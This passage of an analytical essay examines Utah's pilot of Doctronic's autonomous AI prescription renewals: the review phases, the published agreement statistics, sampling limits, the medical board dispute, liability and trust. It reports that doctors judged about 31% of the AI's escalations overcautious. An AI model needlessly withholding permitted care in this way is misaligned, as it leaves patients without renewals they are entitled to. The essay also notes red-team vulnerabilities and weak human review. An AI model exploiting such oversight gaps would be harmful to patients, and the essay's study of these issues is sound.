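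The other conflict concerns phase two, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes as a check of 10% of cases. Under the agreement, sampling starts only in phase three, and the office lists no amendment to that. The agreement therefore requires doctors to review every decision for those 1,000 patients.

The agreement lists measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree, but sets no thresholds for them. It also has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

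Doctronic has a financial reason to stop having doctors review every case. Becker's Hospital Review reports an initial fee of $4 per renewal. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for about a minute and a half of review, with nothing left for running the service. If doctors reviewed only a 10% sample, the same fee would pay for 16 minutes per reviewed case.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, when doctors were still reviewing every request. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

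| | Per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 (91%) |
| First doctor wanted more information | 65 (9%) |
| First or second doctor found the renewal appropriate | 698 (97%) |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 (69%) |
| Doctor thought the AI overcautious | 87 (31%) |

The extra information doctors wanted included laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first had doubts about and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them, which raised agreement from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because second doctors did not re-read the 655 cases where the first doctor had agreed with the AI. If they had, and had questioned 5% of them, another 33 renewals would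 have been in dispute.

The reviewing doctors may have been conscientious, but they worked for Doctronic, whose product could advance only if they agreed with it. They also saw the AI's recommendation, and a reviewer who approved every renewal without reading it would have had an agreement rate of 100%.

Even careful and independent reviewers could have missed errors caused by gaps in the information the AI gathered, because they judged each renewal on that information. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the AI never asks about them. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor sees nothing wrong in the interview and agrees, and the case counts as a success. To find such errors, a doctor would have to interview a random sample of patients independently, or the state would have to check later laboratory results and hospital admissions.

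The results show that the AI did not approve everything, and that doctors reading its interviews rarely saw an obvious reason to refuse. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. This is encouraging, but two doctors reading the same incomplete interview can agree and both be wrong.

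The state welcomed the AI's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Besides reducing the 87 overcautious escalations, such a change would probably give automatic renewals to some of the 193 patients who did need a doctor, and the earlier reviews would not show how many. A retuned system therefore needs a new round of full review, which the agreement does not require.

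### How much can 250 cases show?

The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2% after 250 error-free renewals. The agreement's original wording set a weaker requirement because it counted patients, not renewals. If each of the 250 patients made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72% of them, doctors would have checked 180 renewals, and the limit would have been 1.7%.

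Counting each group of drugs separately is an improvement. With a single total, common drugs such as statins could have made up most of the 250 reviewed renewals, and blood thinners might have passed after only a handful. The agreement sorts its list into at least nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners, psychiatric drugs and eye drops. If those are the groups, doctors must review about 2,250 renewals before the whole list can leave phase one.

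The same problem remains within each group. A drug that accounts for 2% of its group's renewals would appear about five times in 250 renewals. Five correct renewals are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that drug.

More review at this stage would be a modest expense for a company that hopes to operate in many states. At three minutes each, 2,250 reviews take about 112 hours. Lowering the limit from 1.2% to 0.1% in each of nine groups would take 3,000 error-free renewals per group, or 27,000 in total. Reviewing them would take 1,350 hours, about a year's work for one full-time clinician, using the earlier figure of 1,260 hours per year. However, a pilot in one small state might take years to collect that many cases.

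The monthly sample would find errors slowly. If the service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a 5% sample would contain about one error every two months.

### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that without it patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

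The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that practising clinicians had vetted the plan and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. They invited the board to examine the data with them. But the board was mainly concerned about renewals without a doctor's reassessment, and full review doesn't address that concern because it ends with phase one.

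Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a better argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the AI with how patients actually get renewals. In many practices a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little attention to recent test results. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office also points to the harm to patients who run out of medicine, citing an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

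However, the memorandum concedes much of the board's case. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a hospital has told them to stop taking a drug. Doctronic's renewals are for long-term illness, where missing records matter most. The comparison with ordinary practice also remains untested, because the agreement doesn't provide for a control group of patients who renew in the usual way.

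The office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free video appointment. It rejected the requirement because it could exclude the people who most need the service, including the 22% of Utah adults without a primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a further review twice a year. The office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

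In June, after the state had published its figures, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. It argued that agreement rates alone could not establish this. It also took the renewals that doctors had questioned as a sign that doctors were still needed, while the state saw them as normal disagreement between doctors. The published data cannot show which interpretation is correct, because nobody established what the right decision was in those cases.

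Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Human review is episodic in every sample audit, so the group is objecting to autonomous renewal itself, and better data from the pilot would not answer that objection.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, took a more moderate position. She thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis" and had meaningful safeguards, but left it unclear who would answer for errors, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, although the company had bought malpractice insurance for its AI. In its memorandum, the state found that the terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and proposed deleting the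 malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now bars companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry insurance or set aside their own funds. It is still unknown how courts would treat a claim, and Mello told Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that they had hardly been asked to decide the question.

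Mello also warned of scope creep, in which accepting one limited use quickly leads to much broader ones. She considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk, so she was mainly concerned about what would come next.

### Utah's pilots in late 2026

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI in October, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic, Legion and August AI renew existing prescriptions. Nolla's AI goes further, because it can diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. Another company, Expect Fitness, has permission to assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals.

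The state responds to concerns about scope creep by saying that each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, for a limited time. Acne creams and exercises are also low-risk. But within a year of the first agreement, the programme had grown from renewing doctors' prescriptions to making diagnoses, which is the kind of expansion Mello had in mind.

Doctronic moved more slowly and was still in phase one about seven months after the January launch. Its executives hoped to add more drugs, including some for diabetes and weight loss, once the system had proved safe. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the office grants an extension. The office can grant two extensions of up to 12 months each.

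The state has also changed how it oversees the programme. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with officials, and Mello is on the list of the state's healthcare advisers. New proposals will go to outside evaluators the office approves. These changes address the complaint that doctors had no say, but the state does not have to follow their advice.

### Trust that depends on evidence

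Patients and clinicians may accept an autonomous system because they know how often it is wrong, or because something about it comforts them, such as a doctor's name or a regulator's approval. This matters if the system is worse than they think. People who rely on its error rate will trust it less when the rate rises, while those who rely on the name or the approval may not notice the change.

Every AI renewal in Utah's pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, which may be reassuring but does not mean that a doctor checked the renewal or risks a licence over it. The state's public guidance describes this as having an accountable practitioner behind every order, yet in later phases that doctor may never have seen the case. Under the agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division also promises not to take action for unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on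 the AI and merely serves as the named prescriber, though an injured patient can still sue.

There is little good evidence on what patients think. Most of the NHS patients who rated DERM's service highly had been told to expect a second read by a dermatologist, which also reassured staff. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". But those patients had chosen to try the service, a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and people may return to a convenient service without thinking about its safety.

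In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, several clinicians compared AI with medicines, which need approval before use and surveillance afterwards. One said that no law in Jordan settled which AI a clinician could use or who was responsible when it went wrong, so the responsible course was to be very cautious. The American College of Physicians similarly asked for independent evidence, monitoring and clear responsibility. These requests do not show whether clinicians would trust a system more once such safeguards were in place.

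Experience can also create trust without good evidence, as it did for the radiologists who followed made-up suggestions after ten correct ones. Doctronic's reviewers will have seen hundreds of sensible renewals by the time the pilot reaches the sampling stage, so they may agree more readily. The agreement rate would then rise even if the AI had not improved. Adding a few interviews with known errors to the cases would show whether the reviewers were still paying attention.

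### What publication and independence add

Publishing results did not win over Utah's critics. The American College of Physicians had the five-month figures available when it wrote its letter, and it still opposed automatic renewals. But publication did give both sides the same numbers to argue about. Mello had earlier complained that there were no plans to publish the company's findings, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), had in fact promised that the state would share findings, and the state did so four months later.

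The College's main remaining objection was that the evidence was not independent. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues more broadly that companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance after launch. The state replies that it and the licensing division must approve every benchmark. But the only performance study available when Doctronic launched came from the company's own scientists, and it covered 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals.

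According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot. But a third-party team that deliberately tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities that the routine reports had not revealed. The office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users. It also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

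The state has since started an independent evaluation and says it will have outsiders validate the company's data. If auditors only confirm that Doctronic counted its doctors' agreements correctly, the 91% figure will be more credible but no better as a measure of safety. Independent doctors who interview patients themselves could find errors that Doctronic's reviewers had no way to see.

The NHS survey, the Jordanian interviews and the Utah data cannot show whether monitoring itself raises trust, because none of them compares people who knew about monitoring with similar people who did not. A simple experiment could test this by randomly giving patients one of four descriptions of the same AI: no audit, an audit with no result given, an audit that found one error in 1,000 cases, or an audit that found one in 50. If mentioning an audit raised acceptance as much as the good result did, and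 the bad result hardly lowered it, monitoring would be reassuring patients regardless of what it found. If acceptance instead rose and fell with the results, patients would be responding to the evidence. The experiment could also vary whether the company or an outside body had done the audit, to show how much independence matters to patients.
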